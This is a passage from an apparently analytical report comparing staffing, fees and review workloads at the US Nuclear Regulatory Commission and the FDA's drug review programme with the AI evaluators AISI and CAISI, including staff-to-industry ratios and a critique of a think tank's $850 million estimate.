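Based on hours alone, the proposed programme would need less than one person per site. The two resident inspectors at each site together supply 2,962 productive hours, more than twice the new baseline total, and regional specialists do some of the baseline work. The NRC pays the residents to be on site as well as to carry out inspections.

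The 2027 budget request allows for even more people, with 280 FTEs and $65.1 million for inspecting operating reactors, or about 2.9 FTEs per reactor. At that rate, a site with two reactors would account for nearly six FTEs, which is seven times as many as the baseline hours would require. Part of the gap arises because single-reactor sites also have two resident inspectors, which raises the average per reactor. The rest is probably preparation, report-writing, travel and inspections outside the baseline.

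The NRC carries out some of those extra inspections when a plant's performance declines. It grades inspection findings by colour, with Green for very low safety significance, White for low, and further grades for more serious problems. Findings above Green, or poor results on indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, can move a plant into a category that receives supplemental inspections. The hours these take depend on the problem, so the agency needs staff in reserve.

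The inspection cuts could reduce that reserve. King expected residents to spend 232 fewer hours a year on baseline work at each site. They would use 40 to 80 of those hours for the new engineering inspection and another 60 to help with other specialist inspections, leaving roughly 90 to 130 hours, part of which would be available for problems at the plant. King warned that the regional offices, which have traditionally supplied the extra inspectors, would probably have fewer to send. Some resident posts were also hard to keep filled. According to the NRC, seven resident offices fell below 90% of their planned staffing in 2025, although this was better than in earlier years.

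The operator of the two-reactor site would save little. At $337 an hour, its charge for direct inspection time would fall from about $680,000 to $420,000 a year, compared with $11.1 million for the site's two annual fees. Because the NRC has to recover nearly its whole budget through fees, lower service fees push up the annual fee unless the agency also spends less. In 2026, a fall in expected service charges helped to raise the annual fee by $235,000 per reactor.

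### The staff for a design review

The NRC needs a team for a limited time to review a new reactor design. Its 2027 budget request includes 15 FTEs and $3.7 million for one year's work on certifying a small modular reactor, a compact design that can be built largely in a factory. The design is evidently Westinghouse's AP300. The schedule puts acceptance of the application in fiscal year 2026, the main review in 2027, and a final rule in 2028.

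At 1,481 hours each, 15 FTEs supply about 22,200 staff hours in the main year. Those hours would cost about $7.5 million at the full hourly rate, or $3.4 million at the reduced rate if the applicant qualifies for it. These figures exclude the other years and Westinghouse's spending on preparing its case.

Other reviews take fewer people. The NRC planned 49 FTEs for seven construction permits for advanced reactors, or seven per permit, and 43 FTEs for 11 applications to extend existing licences, or about four per application. It also wanted 18 FTEs to work with 13 companies before they applied. Applicants can learn from these early talks what evidence the agency will want, but the agency has to pay for staff before it has an application to decide on.

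Design reviews also make the agency's income uneven. The NRC finished its review of NuScale's US460, another small modular reactor, in fiscal year 2025, and cited this as one reason it expected lower service fees from power reactors in 2026. An AI evaluator funded by hourly charges would also earn less between major model releases, while still having to pay its specialists.

### The ADVANCE Act and the 2025 executive order

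Two reforms are changing how the NRC works. Congress passed the first, the ADVANCE Act, in 2024 to speed up the deployment of new nuclear technology. The act created the reduced hourly rate, raised an existing cap on corporate support to 30% of the budget and required the agency to make licensing and inspection more efficient. It also gave the NRC new hiring powers. The agency had not needed the main ones by the time of its 2027 budget request, because it expected a reorganisation and was hiring few people.

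President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations, set fixed deadlines for decisions and reduce unnecessary burdens in reactor oversight. The agency announced a major reorganisation in February 2026 and later proposed an overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, as Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported. It has also matched its review schedules to the order's 12- and 18-month periods but left the binding deadlines to a later rule.

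Since August 2026 the NRC has had fixed caps on the service fees for applications that end in a final safety evaluation. The caps protect applicants from open-ended bills and give the agency a reason to finish on time. If a difficult review costs more than its cap, presumably other licensees or taxpayers will have to cover the difference, or the staff will have to stop sooner than they would like.

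The commissioners approved the inspection cuts on 25 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) described them as the most substantial revisions since the oversight process began, reducing safety inspection by about 38% and security inspection by 50%. The decision, which Herrera (2026) sent to the staff in *Staff Requirements*, made two important changes to King's proposal. The commissioners kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, but made it smaller and scheduled it every three years. They also changed the new 175-hour engineering inspection from yearly to every three years, which the NRC puts at about 58 hours a year. This second change would cut King's total of 1,245 hours to about 1,130, not counting the hours for the retained team inspection.

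### Who has left

The NRC was growing slightly before the executive order, with net gains of 82 employees in fiscal year 2023 and 68 in 2024. In 2025 it lost 335 people and took on 105, a net loss of 230. Resignations rose from 30 to 127. The agency projected a further net loss of 160 for 2026.

Departures from the NRC rose by 124 in 2025, but only 23 people left that year under the Deferred Resignation Program, which let federal employees agree to leave at a later date. These figures don't really support the NRC's view that the program was the main cause of the increase. The program had a larger effect in 2026, when another 90 people left under it. The agency expects departures to stay high, largely because private employers compete for the same people.

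The NRC is short of mechanical engineers, risk specialists, radiation-protection experts and resident inspectors, among others, and it expects many more applications. GAO, Congress's audit office, called on the NRC to improve how it assesses its workforce needs in *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026. The 2027 budget request would nevertheless cut the agency to 2,606 full-time equivalents, 315 fewer than Congress funded in 2025.

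Research staffing would shrink fastest. Research on operating and new reactors had 185 FTEs in the 2025 budget and would have 134 in 2027, a fall of 28%, compared with 11% for the agency as a whole. The NRC's researchers check safety questions independently of the companies, for example by developing their own computer models of accidents, so the cuts could leave reviewers more dependent on the applicant's own analysis.

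### The dispute over speed and depth

Both parts of government that control the NRC complain that it is too slow and costs too much, and some of the complaint comes from the agency itself. At the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026), one member described the committee's efforts to make the NRC work "smarter, faster and cheaper" without compromising safety. *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the agency's chair, Ho Nieh, has argued that regulators must license reactors more quickly because demand for power is soaring.

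There is good evidence that the NRC could save some effort. Its staff reorganised their reviews of licence extensions and significantly reduced the hours needed. King's team also looked at ten years of results from the inspection procedure for checking how plants find and fix problems. The procedure produced 972 findings, of which only 12 were rated White, and the large team inspection held every two years found none of those 12. Resident and regional inspectors found the more serious problems during their ordinary work.

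Plants have also become safer by several measures. The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by around 60% over about 25 years. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have occurred at about half the rate of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. King concluded that the plants' performance justified lighter inspection.

Commissioner Bradley Crowell supported much of the plan but thought this reasoning incomplete. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he pointed out that the team inspection is meant to test whether a plant's own system for catching problems works. If it does, serious findings should be rare. He also called the staff's account of past inspection hours somewhat misleading. King had compared 2,165 hours per site in 2000 with about 2,000 in 2026, which makes the effort look nearly constant, but the hours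 had risen to almost 2,400 between 2007 and 2012.

That peak makes the safety record harder to interpret. Plants became safer while inspection first increased and then declined, and companies were improving equipment and maintenance over the same period. The trend is equally compatible with King's view that safer plants need less inspection and with the view that inspection helped make them safer. There is no comparison group of plants that operated without inspection to show how much difference it made.

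King acknowledged drawbacks, including that smaller inspections might miss hidden faults and that early signs of decline might be discovered later. The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a finding, so a problem generally must have had some actual impact to count. Plants must still correct lesser problems, but fewer of them will appear in public reports. If the number of findings falls in the next few years, the new threshold will be partly responsible, so the decline will be a poor argument for further cuts.

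Crowell also wrote that experienced inspectors and licensing reviewers are not interchangeable and that short training courses cannot easily replace them. But the commissioners told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency shifts resources from oversight to licensing. Crowell recalled that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had faulted the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and neglecting the ones already running. He had also asked that the engineering inspection, including its yearly schedule, not be cut further without a thorough review of how the new version worked, but the commissioners immediately changed the schedule to once every three years.

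Independence is harder to measure. The NRC has up to five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. That gives it steadier leadership than CAISSI, which lost two directors within months. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) described the aims of the current reforms as speed, efficiency and consistency, and warned Congress and the administration not to damage public confidence in the agency's independent, expert oversight. Nieh has responded to such worries by saying that independence does not mean isolation.

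The NRC plans to finish its first assessment of the inspection changes by December 2028. Until then it will operate with fewer inspection hours and, if Congress accepts its request, fewer staff, while applications for new reactors increase.

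## How the Food and Drug Administration is funded and staffed for drug review

The FDA spent $1.76 billion and used 5,153 full-time-equivalent staff to review new medicines in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress*. Both figures are about 1.8 times those of the entire Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Drug companies paid 77% of the cost through user fees, and taxpayers paid the rest.

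The fees come from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which Congress passed in 1992. The programme covers new drugs and biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies, from the first trials in people to safety monitoring after approval, but excludes generic copies. It costs about $341,000 per FTE, close to the NRC's $347,000. The FDA also reports an "average total cost per FTE" of about $236,000, but its *Five-Year Financial Plan* shows that this covers only pay and benefits. A budget for a new regulator based on that figure would be about 30% too low.

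The FDA's budget justification for fiscal year 2027 divides the money differently. Its human drugs programme includes generics but leaves out most biological products.

| Human drugs programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $2,429 million | $2,498 million | $2,537 million |
| From user fees | $1,704 million (70%) | $1,813 million (73%) | $1,905 million (75%) |
| FTEs | 8,057 | 6,929 | 6,952 |

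For 2027 the administration wants to cut the taxpayers' contribution by $53 million while fees rise by $92 million.

### One application from start to finish

Companies filed 157 applications for new medicines in fiscal year 2025, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. About half were for biological products or new molecular entities, which are active ingredients that the agency has never approved. Most of the others were for new forms or combinations of known ingredients. That year the FDA approved just over 60 applications for new ingredients and biological products, many of them filed in earlier years.

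The FDA's work on a drug starts long before the company applies for approval. Companies ask the agency for advice on their trials, and in 2025 they requested more than 5,000 meetings. They also submitted 133 trial plans for special protocol assessment, in which the agency reviews the trial's design and aims to reply within 45 days. If a trial looks unsafe, the FDA can put it on hold.

The application contains the trial results and data on how the drug acts in the body and how the company makes it. On the review team, a physician weighs benefit against harm, a statistician checks the analysis, a toxicologist and a clinical pharmacologist look at safety and dose, and a chemist examines the manufacturing. A project manager keeps the team on schedule. In 2025 the Office of New Drugs, which leads the reviews, had about 1,310 FTEs in the PDUFA programme. The office that includes the statisticians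 had about 600, and the office for manufacturing quality had about 440.

The team has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is not, the FDA refuses to file it and returns 75% of the fee. This check keeps reviewers from spending months on an application with missing evidence.

The FDA then aims to decide within ten months of filing, or within six under priority review, which is for drugs that would be a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. Including the 60 days before filing, the target for a drug with a new active ingredient is 12 months, or 8 under priority review. The agency has promised to meet these targets in 90% of cases. It can extend the deadline by three months if the company submits major new material during the review.

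Inspectors visit factories and check how companies ran their trials. The part of the inspections office that deals with drug manufacturing supplied about 128 full-time-equivalent staff to the programme in 2025.

At the end of a review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response" letter listing what is wrong. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, which starts a new review period of two or six months. The FDA took 12 months to turn down Rapiblyk, a heart drug from AOP Orphan Pharmaceuticals. The company took another 12 months to respond, and the FDA approved the drug about six months later. An epinephrine product from Fresenius Kabi needed five rounds of review and more than four years, about half of which the company spent preparing its responses.

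A company can also appeal to more senior officials. The FDA counted only seven responses to such appeals in 2025, perhaps because companies can settle most disagreements in meetings or by resubmitting.

The FDA also reviews changes to drugs it has already approved. In 2025, companies submitted about 3,450 proposed manufacturing changes and 280 requests for other changes, such as adding a new use. The FDA sets target dates for these reviews too.

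### What a review costs

The FDA reports that it spends an average of 7,849 staff hours reviewing a new ingredient or biological product, and 2,922 hours on any other new drug application. At the NRC's rate of 1,481 productive hours per person per year, 7,849 hours is a year's work for about 5.3 people. The NRC plans about 22,200 hours for the main year of a reactor design review, nearly three times as many.

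The cost appears in FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The agency spent $290.4 million on 76 applications for new ingredients and biological products from fiscal year 2024, an average of $3.8 million each. It has never tracked the cost of priority reviews separately, so it estimates that by assuming that a six-month review costs 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67, times as much as a ten-month one. With 42 priority and 34 standard reviews, and *a* as the cost of a standard review:

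(42 × 1.67*a*) + 34*a* = $290.4 million

This gives $2.79 million for a standard review and $4.66 million for a priority review. The average is reliable, but the gap between the two depends on the assumed multiplier. With a shorter deadline, the same reviewers may put off other work without spending many more hours in total. However, the FDA cites outside research that supports a multiplier between 1.48 and 2.35.

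These reviews account for about 11% of the programme's 5,153 FTEs. At the average hours per application, the 157 applications filed in 2025 would take about 830,000 hours, or roughly 560 FTEs. The other 89% covers advice during trials, changes to approved products, safety monitoring, research, policy and administration. There is a similar gap at the NRC between scheduled inspection hours and the number of inspectors employed. Multiplying the expected number of decisions by the hours each takes would therefore greatly underestimate a regulator's staff.

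### Who produces the evidence

Even the full count of 5,153 FTEs excludes most of the work of testing drugs, because drug companies design the trials, recruit the patients, pay the hospitals and analyse the results. The agency would need many times its present staff and budget to run the trials itself.

The company that stands to profit from a drug pays for its trials, but it also has a reason to present the drug in the best light. To limit this problem, the FDA comments on a trial's design before the trial begins, when the company can still change what it measures. The agency's statisticians can reanalyse the data, and its inspectors can compare the reported results with records at the trial sites. The FDA also does some of its own research and uses the Sentinel system to study the safety of drugs after approval.

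AISI and CAISI do much of their own testing, so they need more staff per product than the FDA's hours would suggest. To check developers' tests instead, as the FDA checks trials, they would need comparable powers to see the underlying data, comment on test designs and inspect testing sites.

### How PDUFA sets the fees

PDUFA starts from the total the FDA may collect and divides it among the companies. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* applies the formula for that year, which gives these amounts:

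| Step | Amount, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Base, carried over from the previous year | $1,434.4 million |
| Inflation adjustment (5.03%) | $72.2 million |
| Hiring and retention of specialists | $4.0 million |
| Adjustment for forecast workload | $0 |
| New posts agreed with the industry | $4.9 million |
| Adjustment to the cash reserve | $0 |
| Other direct costs | $40.6 million |
| Total to collect | $1,556.0 million |

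The next year's base is this total minus the reserve adjustment and the other direct costs, so increases for inflation and staff become permanent. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists the 2027 base as $1,515.4 million.

The inflation adjustment combines consumer price inflation with the three-year average growth in the FDA's pay and benefits per full-time equivalent employee. This protects the agency when federal salaries rise faster than prices.

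To set the workload adjustment, the FDA forecasts how many applications and other submissions it will receive, and managers decide whether the extra work justifies more money. The adjustment added $23.9 million in 2024, $1.5 million in 2025 and nothing in 2026. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the FDA's drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer posts it had created with these funds.

The FDA raises 20% of its prescription drug user fees from applications and 80% from program fees, which companies pay each year for products already on the market. For 2027, the fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753 and the program fee is $416,857 per product, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page. The fee is half as much for an application that needs no new clinical data. Small companies can get a waiver for their first application, and drugs for rare diseases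 are often exempt. In 2025, companies paid the fee on the equivalent of 68 full applications and did not pay it on another 51.

The split between application and program fees makes the FDA's income steadier. In 2024 application fees came in 25% below the forecast, but program fees were 6% above it, so the total fell short by only 0.1%. The NRC has nearly the same balance, with 77% of its fee income from annual charges. But the NRC also bills by the hour, whereas the FDA pools its fees, so a company pays the same for a difficult application as for an easy one.

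Congress also tried to stop fees from replacing taxpayers' money. The FDA may collect the fees only if its general appropriation stays above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation, and if it spends a minimum amount of appropriated money on drug review. In 2025 that minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million. When appropriations fail to keep up with costs, the FDA may cut activities outside drug review to reach the minimum.

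### Review times since 1992

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) amid long backlogs and unpredictable review timelines, according to American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*. Patients often waited years for new treatments, according to *PDUFA*, a page by the biotechnology industry's lobby group, BIO. In the early 1990s, the FDA typically took around two years to review a new drug. The act's user fees paid for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines.

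Approval now takes about half as long. The median time was close to 12 months for standard applications in almost every year from 2016 to 2025, and about 8 months for priority applications. The exception was 2023, when the standard median rose to 15 months, partly because more applications than usual were for new ingredients and many of those had three-month extensions. These medians include the time companies spent answering objections but exclude drugs that never won approval.

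The programme grew by 16% between 2021 and 2025, from 4,461 to 5,153 FTEs, but approvals did not get faster, as one would expect when most decisions arrive at the deadline. The extra staff then do work that median approval times do not measure, such as holding more meetings, meeting new commitments to the industry and possibly reviewing applications more thoroughly.

### The layoffs of 2025

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA. The department said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but reviewers also depend on the staff who arrange meetings, run computer systems and hire their colleagues.

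The PDUFA programme gained 152 FTEs in fiscal year 2025 despite layoffs, but much of that increase was at headquarters, where a reorganisation makes the numbers hard to compare. The drug centre lost 41 FTEs. The figures also include the months worked by people who lost their jobs partway through the year.

The FDA's estimates for October 2025 show the reduction much more clearly. The human drugs programme had an estimated 6,929 FTEs, 14% below the 2025 figure. Across the agency, FTEs paid from PDUFA fees fell from 4,505 to 3,794. The FDA had also planned to fill 82 of the new posts it had promised the industry for 2025, but it filled only 24.

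So far, the measured effect on reviews is small. The FDA met all ten of its review targets for fiscal year 2024 applications. As of 30 September 2025, it was meeting eight of the ten for fiscal year 2025 applications and missing the other two because of one late decision in each group. All 22 of its decisions on 2025 applications for new ingredients and biological products were on time, but another 47 were pending.

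The FDA did less well on meetings, scheduling 83% of one common type on time against a target of 90%. But it had missed several of its procedural targets for 2024 too, so the layoffs cannot explain the whole shortfall. Most of the reviews that began after the layoffs were still unfinished in September 2025, so the final results for that year's applications will be a much better test of the layoffs' effect.

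The layoffs may also have lowered the industry's fees. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggested staff reductions and a recovery in the number of paying applications as possible reasons for the drop in 2027. Both are consistent with the fee formula. If the FDA employs fewer people than its fees allow for, the unspent money builds up in a reserve, and the law requires the agency to lower its fees once that reserve exceeds 14 weeks of operating costs. The FDA had forecast a reserve of $522 million for the end of fiscal year 2026, about $94 million over the limit.

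### Do fees and deadlines bend the FDA's judgment?

The FDA receives no bonus for approving a drug. The company pays the application fee when it submits, and the agency keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug. Companies also pay an annual program fee for each approved product, but the total is set in advance, so more products mainly mean a lower fee for each.

The industry has more influence through the law's renewal every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the companies negotiate the targets and put them in a written agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. The next agreement is due in Congress by 15 January 2027, and the current law expires on 30 September 2027 (BIO, 2026). The FDA has good reason to keep the companies negotiating, because the programme would lose about three-quarters of its income if the law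 lapsed. A reserve the size of the one it held at the end of 2025 would replace the missing fees for less than 12 weeks.

The agreement also influences what the FDA works on. It sets dozens of targets for fast decisions and prompt replies to companies. The FDA can spend PDUFA money on safety monitoring after approval, but not on reviewing advertisements once a drug is on sale or on most other enforcement.

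BIO argues that the fees speed up reviews without changing the FDA's standards. But the Personalized Medicine Coalition (2026), a group of nearly 200 institutions from across health care, asked Congress to fund any increase for 2027 from taxes rather than a larger share of fees. User fees already cover slightly more than half of the FDA's total budget. Nelson Mullins' *FDA's Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda* called this a historic high and contrasted it with the administration's earlier concern about industry influence.

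The best-known evidence of harm concerns the deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a PDUFA deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and they were also more likely to receive a severe safety warning. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the deadlines had changed the FDA's decisions, presumably because reviewers under pressure left some doubts unresolved.

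FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the difference was no longer statistically significant with corrected data. Carpenter and his colleagues accepted some corrections but stood by their main conclusion. Few drugs are withdrawn, so even the original estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Difficult cases may also take longer to review and turn out to be riskier, regardless of the deadline.

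Decisions still cluster before the target date. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA approved 22 standard applications for new ingredients and biological products at the first attempt, 19 of them within about two weeks of the 12-month target. Teams may be rushing to finish, or they may be sensibly using all the time they have. This clustering also makes the 2008 comparison hard to repeat, because so few standard approvals now come at any other time.

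The FDA can meet a review deadline by either approving or rejecting an application. By September 2025, about a quarter of the priority applications from 2024 and a third of the standard ones had not won approval in the first round. The agency also sometimes misses a deadline. It spent 30 months on its first review of the cancer drug penpulimab, which it rejected and later approved.

The FDA is under growing pressure to review drugs faster. Its budget request describes a pilot scheme in which companies can get a decision within months if they agree to make a drug more affordable, manufacture it in the United States or meet an unmet medical need. The agency gave vouchers for these faster decisions to 18 products in 2025. The first two conditions are unrelated to the strength of the evidence or the time needed to check it. The FDA is also offering these faster decisions with a smaller staff.

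## What the staff-to-industry ratios show

A staff-to-industry ratio divides a regulator's staff or budget by a measure of the industry it oversees. This makes it easier to compare a small evaluator with a large regulator, but the result depends heavily on the measure used. AISI has about two-thirds as many people per AI developer as the NRC has per reactor. But AISI's budget is about 0.13% of the revenue of one developer, Anthropic, while the NRC's is roughly 2.6% of the revenue of all American reactors.

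### How big the AI industry is

The number of frontier developers is debatable. The US government tests, or wants to test, new models from five companies: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Adding Meta and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord in September 2026, would make seven. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the American center to assess foreign and open models as well, and the administration's 2027 budget request included money for testing Chinese models. The ratios below use five developers, which makes the evaluators look better staffed than a longer list would.

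Those five companies release new models often. Anthropic's major releases in 2026 include nine models: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5, and three versions of Mythos. OpenAI released at least four: GPT-5.5 and the Sol, Luna and Astra versions of GPT-6. If Google, Microsoft and xAI also released four each, which is a guess, the total for the year would be 25. Counting every minor update would give a much larger number.

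Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has made its size easier to measure. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026) puts employee costs at $107,000 per worker per month, which also works out at about 5,300 people.

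Revenue is harder to estimate because it is growing so fast. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the third-quarter rate, it would take in $68 billion a year. It took in only about $35 billion over the previous twelve months, judging by the revenue of $6.6 million per employee given in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

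The revenue and employment ratios for AI use Anthropic alone, because company-wide totals for Google and Microsoft would be misleading. Both companies earn most of their money from products other than AI and employ most of their people on them. Adding the other developers would make both ratios smaller.

### Four ratios for four agencies

US nuclear plants earn an estimated $37 billion a year. This assumes 95 reactors that each have a capacity of about one gigawatt, run 90% of the time and sell their electricity for $50 per megawatt-hour, which comes to about $394 million per reactor. The other industry totals are round estimates: 60,000 workers at nuclear plants, $500 billion a year in US prescription drug sales and 350,000 jobs in US drug manufacturing. These estimates are precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 0.1% from one of 3%, but not a ratio of 15 from one of 18.

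| | AISI | CAISSI | NRC | FDA drug review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff per company, reactor or product overseen | 100 ÷ 5 developers = 20 | 33 ÷ 5 developers = 6.6 | 2,802 ÷ 95 reactors = 29 | 5,153 ÷ 5,539 products = 0.9 |
| Staff per product or change decided each year | 100 ÷ 25 models = 4 | 33 ÷ 25 models = 1.3 | 2,802 ÷ 777 licensing tasks = 3.6 | 5,153 ÷ 157 applications = 33 |
| Budget as a share of industry revenue | $89 million ÷ $68 billion = 0.13% | $10 million ÷ $68 billion = 0.015% | $971.5 million ÷ $37 billion = 2.6% | $1.76 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.35% |
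| Staff per thousand industry employees | 100 ÷ 5.3 = 19 | 33 ÷ 5.3 = 6 | 2,802 ÷ 60 = 47 | 5,153 ÷ 350 = 15 |

AISI's figure covers only its technical staff. CAISI's staff count of 33 is an estimate based on its budget, so its staff ratios add no information beyond its budget ratios. The NRC's column covers the whole agency, including people who regulate hospitals and fuel factories. Its 777 licensing tasks are a forecast for 2027. The evaluators make no binding decisions, so their columns count the models that a classifying body would have to decide on.

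AISI is above the FDA in some rows and below it in others. It has about 20 times as many people per company as the FDA has per product, but an eighth as many per new product each year. Its share of revenue is a little over a third of the FDA's, and its staff per thousand employees is slightly higher. CAISI is below the NRC in every row, by a factor of about 3 per decision and about 180 by revenue.

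Much of the gap between the last two rows arises because AI companies earn so much per employee. In a comparison of ten large American media and technology firms, Fried found that only Nvidia earned more per employee than Anthropic. On the estimates above, nuclear plants earn about $620,000 per worker and drug manufacturers about $1.4 million, while Anthropic earned $6.6 million per worker over the past year. An evaluator can therefore look well staffed relative to a developer's workforce but very small relative to its sales.

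The 5,539 products counted for the FDA are those on the market that could owe its annual program fee. According to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, companies paid the fee on 2,781 and owed nothing on the other 2,758. Counting only the products with a paid fee would double the ratio to 1.9. Either way, most approved drugs need little attention in a given year, unlike a reactor with two resident inspectors.

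Counting decisions is worse, because decisions vary in size. The FDA has 33 staff per decision if only its 157 new applications are counted. Adding its 3,450 manufacturing changes and 280 other changes to approved drugs lowers the ratio to 1.3, while counting only the 60 or so approvals of new ingredients and biological products raises it to about 86.

The NRC has the same problem in a more extreme form. Its 777 tasks are mostly changes to existing plants, and it completes very few decisions on new reactors. In five of the eight quarters from April 2024 to March 2026, it finished no new-reactor licensing action of the type it tracks for timeliness. If its 317 new-reactor staff finished one such action in a year, the ratio would be 317 people per decision. With four it would be 79, and with none it would be undefined, even though the staff would have been equally busy in each case.

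With AI, it is hard to decide when an update becomes a new product. Five improvements to one model may require five small checks or five full classifications. With 25 releases a year, AISI has four technical staff for each. In practice, it has tested about one model a month, which comes to eight technical staff per test, although not all of them do testing.

### Twenty people per developer

AISI's staff per developer compares fairly well with the NRC's staff per reactor, and corrections to the staff numbers make AISI look better still.

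The NRC has 2,802 staff, or 29 per reactor, but only 1,698 of them, about 18 per reactor, work directly on operating and new reactors. AISI has 20 technical staff per developer. IFP assumed six to ten technical staff per support worker, in line with AISI and METR. At that ratio, AISI would have 110 to 117 staff in total, or about 22 or 23 per developer.

AISI still has more staff per developer than the NRC has per reactor when only the people who do the examining are counted. At the NRC, 485 staff work on the oversight of operating reactors and 325 on licensing, or 8.5 per reactor. By a rough estimate, 57 people at AISI test models or safeguards, or 11 per developer.

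The weak point of this comparison is that it treats one developer like one reactor. On the estimates above, a reactor has about 630 workers. Anthropic has about eight times as many, and its annualized revenue is about 170 times a reactor's. It probably now earns more than the entire American nuclear fleet. AISI's 20 people per developer therefore amount to between two and three per reactor-sized workforce, well below the NRC's 18 per reactor.

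The gap is even larger when measured by revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns the equivalent of AISI's £66 million budget in about half a day. The extra money announced in October would raise AISI's budget from 0.13% of Anthropic's annualized revenue to about 0.21%, if the Treasury spreads it over three years. Measured against Anthropic's revenue for the past twelve months, AISI's budget would be 0.25% even without the new money, not far below the FDA's 0.35%.

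Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year. AISI's present budget of £66 million would have been 1.6% of that and would have looked generous. A year later, the share is a twelfth as large because Anthropic's revenue has grown. A budget tied to that revenue would have grown twelvefold, though testing Anthropic's models has presumably not become twelve times as much work.

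Revenue is a better guide to what the industry could pay than to what its regulator needs. A reactor's annual NRC fees of $5.9 million are about 1.5% of its estimated revenue, and Anthropic could pay AISI's whole budget with less than a tenth of that share of its own revenue. But revenue gives too wide a range for planning an AI regulator's budget, because the result depends on which existing agency the government copies. From Anthropic's revenue alone, the FDA's 0.35% would give the regulator about $240 million a year, and the NRC's 2.6% would give it about $1.8 billion.

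The number of developers has the opposite weakness, because it stays the same when a company doubles its releases or starts selling a model that can do far more damage. It reflects some of the staff an evaluator needs, such as people who know each company's systems and maintain the relationship, but it doesn't reflect most of the testing work.

### The $850 million claim

IFP instead compared the two evaluators by their share of government spending. In arguing for a larger American center, it said the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same fraction of its total government budget to AI evaluation as the UK does. Its article does not give the AISI budget or the two government totals used to calculate this figure.

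Scaling AISI's budget by total government spending gives a much lower US equivalent, about $340 million. AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of British public spending, which is about £1.35 trillion a year, and the US federal government spends about $7 trillion. The table gives rounded results for some other bases of comparison.

| British base | American base | US equivalent of £66 million |
|---|---|---|
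| All public spending, £1.35 trillion | Federal spending, $7 trillion | $340 million |
| All public spending, £1.35 trillion | Federal, state and local spending, $11 trillion | $540 million |
| Size of the economy, £3 trillion | Size of the economy, $30.5 trillion | $670 million |
| Departments' day-to-day budgets, £520 billion | Federal spending, $7 trillion | $890 million |

Only the last row comes close to $850 million, but it compares British departmental budgets, which leave out most pensions, benefits and debt interest, with an American total that includes them. IFP may have made the same comparison, or it may have used a larger figure for AISI. Scaling from all British public spending would give $850 million only if AISI cost about £164 million a year. Even with the October money, its annual budget is likely to be about £106 million, which would scale to $550 million in federal spending.

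So the $850 million is probably too high by a factor of about two and a half. But IFP's broader point is still right, because even $340 million is 34 times the center's $10 million appropriation, or 23 times the $15 million that IFP counts by including the technology loan.

A better objection is that the work of testing models does not grow with the size of the country. AISI and CAISI examine many of the same models, and a test of Claude needs about as many specialists in London as in Washington. By contrast, a country with ten times as many nuclear reactors has ten times as many sites to inspect. IFP seems to have treated $850 million as an illustration, because it estimates, task by task, that CAISI needs $84 million a year, which is close to what AISI already spends.

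### Are the NRC and FDA the right size?

An older regulator's staffing ratio is a useful target only if that regulator has about the right number of people. It is not safe to assume that either American agency does.

The NRC's 2027 budget request would leave it with 18% fewer full-time equivalents than Congress funded in 2018, though its budget would be only 5% smaller. The number of reactors has changed little since 2018, so an AI agency modelled on the NRC of that year would be larger than one modelled on the NRC of 2027. The commissioners disagreed about 2027 staffing at the Senate hearing in May, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC commissioners offer differing views on fiscal 2027 staff budgeting* (2026).

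The ratio has moved the other way at the FDA. The agency converts applications into full equivalents, so one without new clinical data counts as half an application.

| Fiscal year | Drug review staff (FTEs) | Full application equivalents | Staff per equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
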